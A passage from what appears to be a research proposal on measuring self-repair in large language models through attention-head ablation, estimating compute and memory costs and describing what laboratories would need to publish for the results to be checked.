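For long reasoning, researchers could apply the same ablation in three conditions:

- the model answers immediately
- the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers
- the model reads the intact model's reasoning and then answers

Suppose the ablated model gets 40% of problems right when it answers immediately, 70% when it writes its own reasoning first, and 85% when it reads the intact model's reasoning instead. Writing would then recover 30 points, and errors in the ablated model's reasoning would account for the remaining 15-point gap. Because the text is held constant in the last condition, measuring repair at individual tokens there would show how much compensation happens within a single forward pass.

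### What the experiments would cost

The following estimate is only illustrative. Take a model with 6,400 attention heads and 49 billion active parameters, and a set of 1,000 prompts with 100 tokens each. A forward pass needs about two operations per active parameter per token, so one run over the prompts takes

$$2 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^5 \approx 10^{16} \text{ operations}$$

Ablating each head in turn requires 6,400 runs, or about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible speed for a modern GPU, this takes about 44 GPU-hours, or under three hours on 16 GPUs. Reusing the intact run's results up to the ablated layer would roughly halve the computation.

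| Experiment | Runs over the prompts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 6,400 | 44 |
| All pairs among 100 chosen heads | 4,950 | 34 |
| All pairs of heads | 20 million | 140,000 |
| Each edge alone | about 64 million | 440,000 |
| All sets of three heads | 44 billion | 300 million |

The number of edges is an extrapolation from GPT-2 Small that assumes it grows with the square of the number of heads.

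The self-repair experiment needs less compute than any row in the table. One run of the intact model gives the direct effect of every head, so ranking the heads takes almost no extra compute. Five tasks, three deficits, four types of ablation and four conditions make 240 runs, which take less than two GPU-hours in total.

Searching for backup heads takes the most compute. Testing all pairs of heads would take one processor about 16 years, but once the main heads are known, conditional co-ablation needs only about another 44 GPU-hours. Gradient methods also take little compute, but they need software that can run backward passes, which inference engines generally don't support.

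Real experiments would take longer than the estimate. Gupta and colleagues used the TransformerLens library, which took 45 times as long as vLLM-Lens in the vLLM-Lens developers' own test on a 30-billion-parameter model. A similar slowdown would turn 44 GPU-hours into about 2,000. Long reasoning would increase the time further. With 10,000 tokens per answer, ablating each head would take at least 4,400 GPU-hours, and probably far more because the model has to write one token at a time.

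Memory is a bigger obstacle for most academic groups. Even if only 49 billion parameters are active, the processors have to hold every parameter in the model. A trillion parameters at 16-bit precision take up 2 terabytes, which fills 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The newsletter Latent Space cites an estimate that Kimi K3 needs about eight of AMD's MI355X processors, which have much more memory, just to load.

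Gupta and colleagues ran everything at 32 bits. At that precision, a trillion parameters would take 4 terabytes of memory. Lower precision would take less but could affect the results. Running the smaller models at both precisions would show whether rounding changes the repair percentage enough to matter.

### Measurements that only the laboratories can make

Only the developers can measure self-repair and faithfulness in models whose weights are private, or compare those models before and after reinforcement learning. They are also the most likely to have the compute for two other experiments. One is to train several large models that differ only in random seed. The other is to train a large model in a way that prevents the overshoot Gupta and colleagues describe, and see whether copy suppression still develops.

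A single percentage from a laboratory would be almost impossible to check. To make the result useful, the developer would need to publish:

- the prompts, the rule for choosing heads, and the code
- for each prompt, the scores of the intact, partly ablated and fully ablated models
- the direct effect of everything it ablated, and the doses
- results from the same code on an open model
- the number of layers and heads, and at least the relative sizes of the models

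The open-model results matter most because outsiders could reproduce them and find mistakes in the method. For closed models, developers could publish relative sizes, which would reveal less than parameter counts but still let readers look for a trend with scale. Anthropic ran the same concept swaps on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but readers can't plot the results against scale without at least the ratios between the models' sizes.

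Publishing the plan before the experiment would make it harder to report only the favourable tasks. Outsiders could also supply the held-out prompts after the developer had fixed the choice of heads.

A developer could also offer a remote service, as NDIF does. It would run ablation requests from approved researchers on its own computers and return only the change in the logit difference. The weights would stay private, but the developer would have to limit the number of requests, since enough of them could reveal a good deal about the model's design. Researchers would have to trust that the developer had run the right model, so they would want to include some requests for an open model whose results they already knew.
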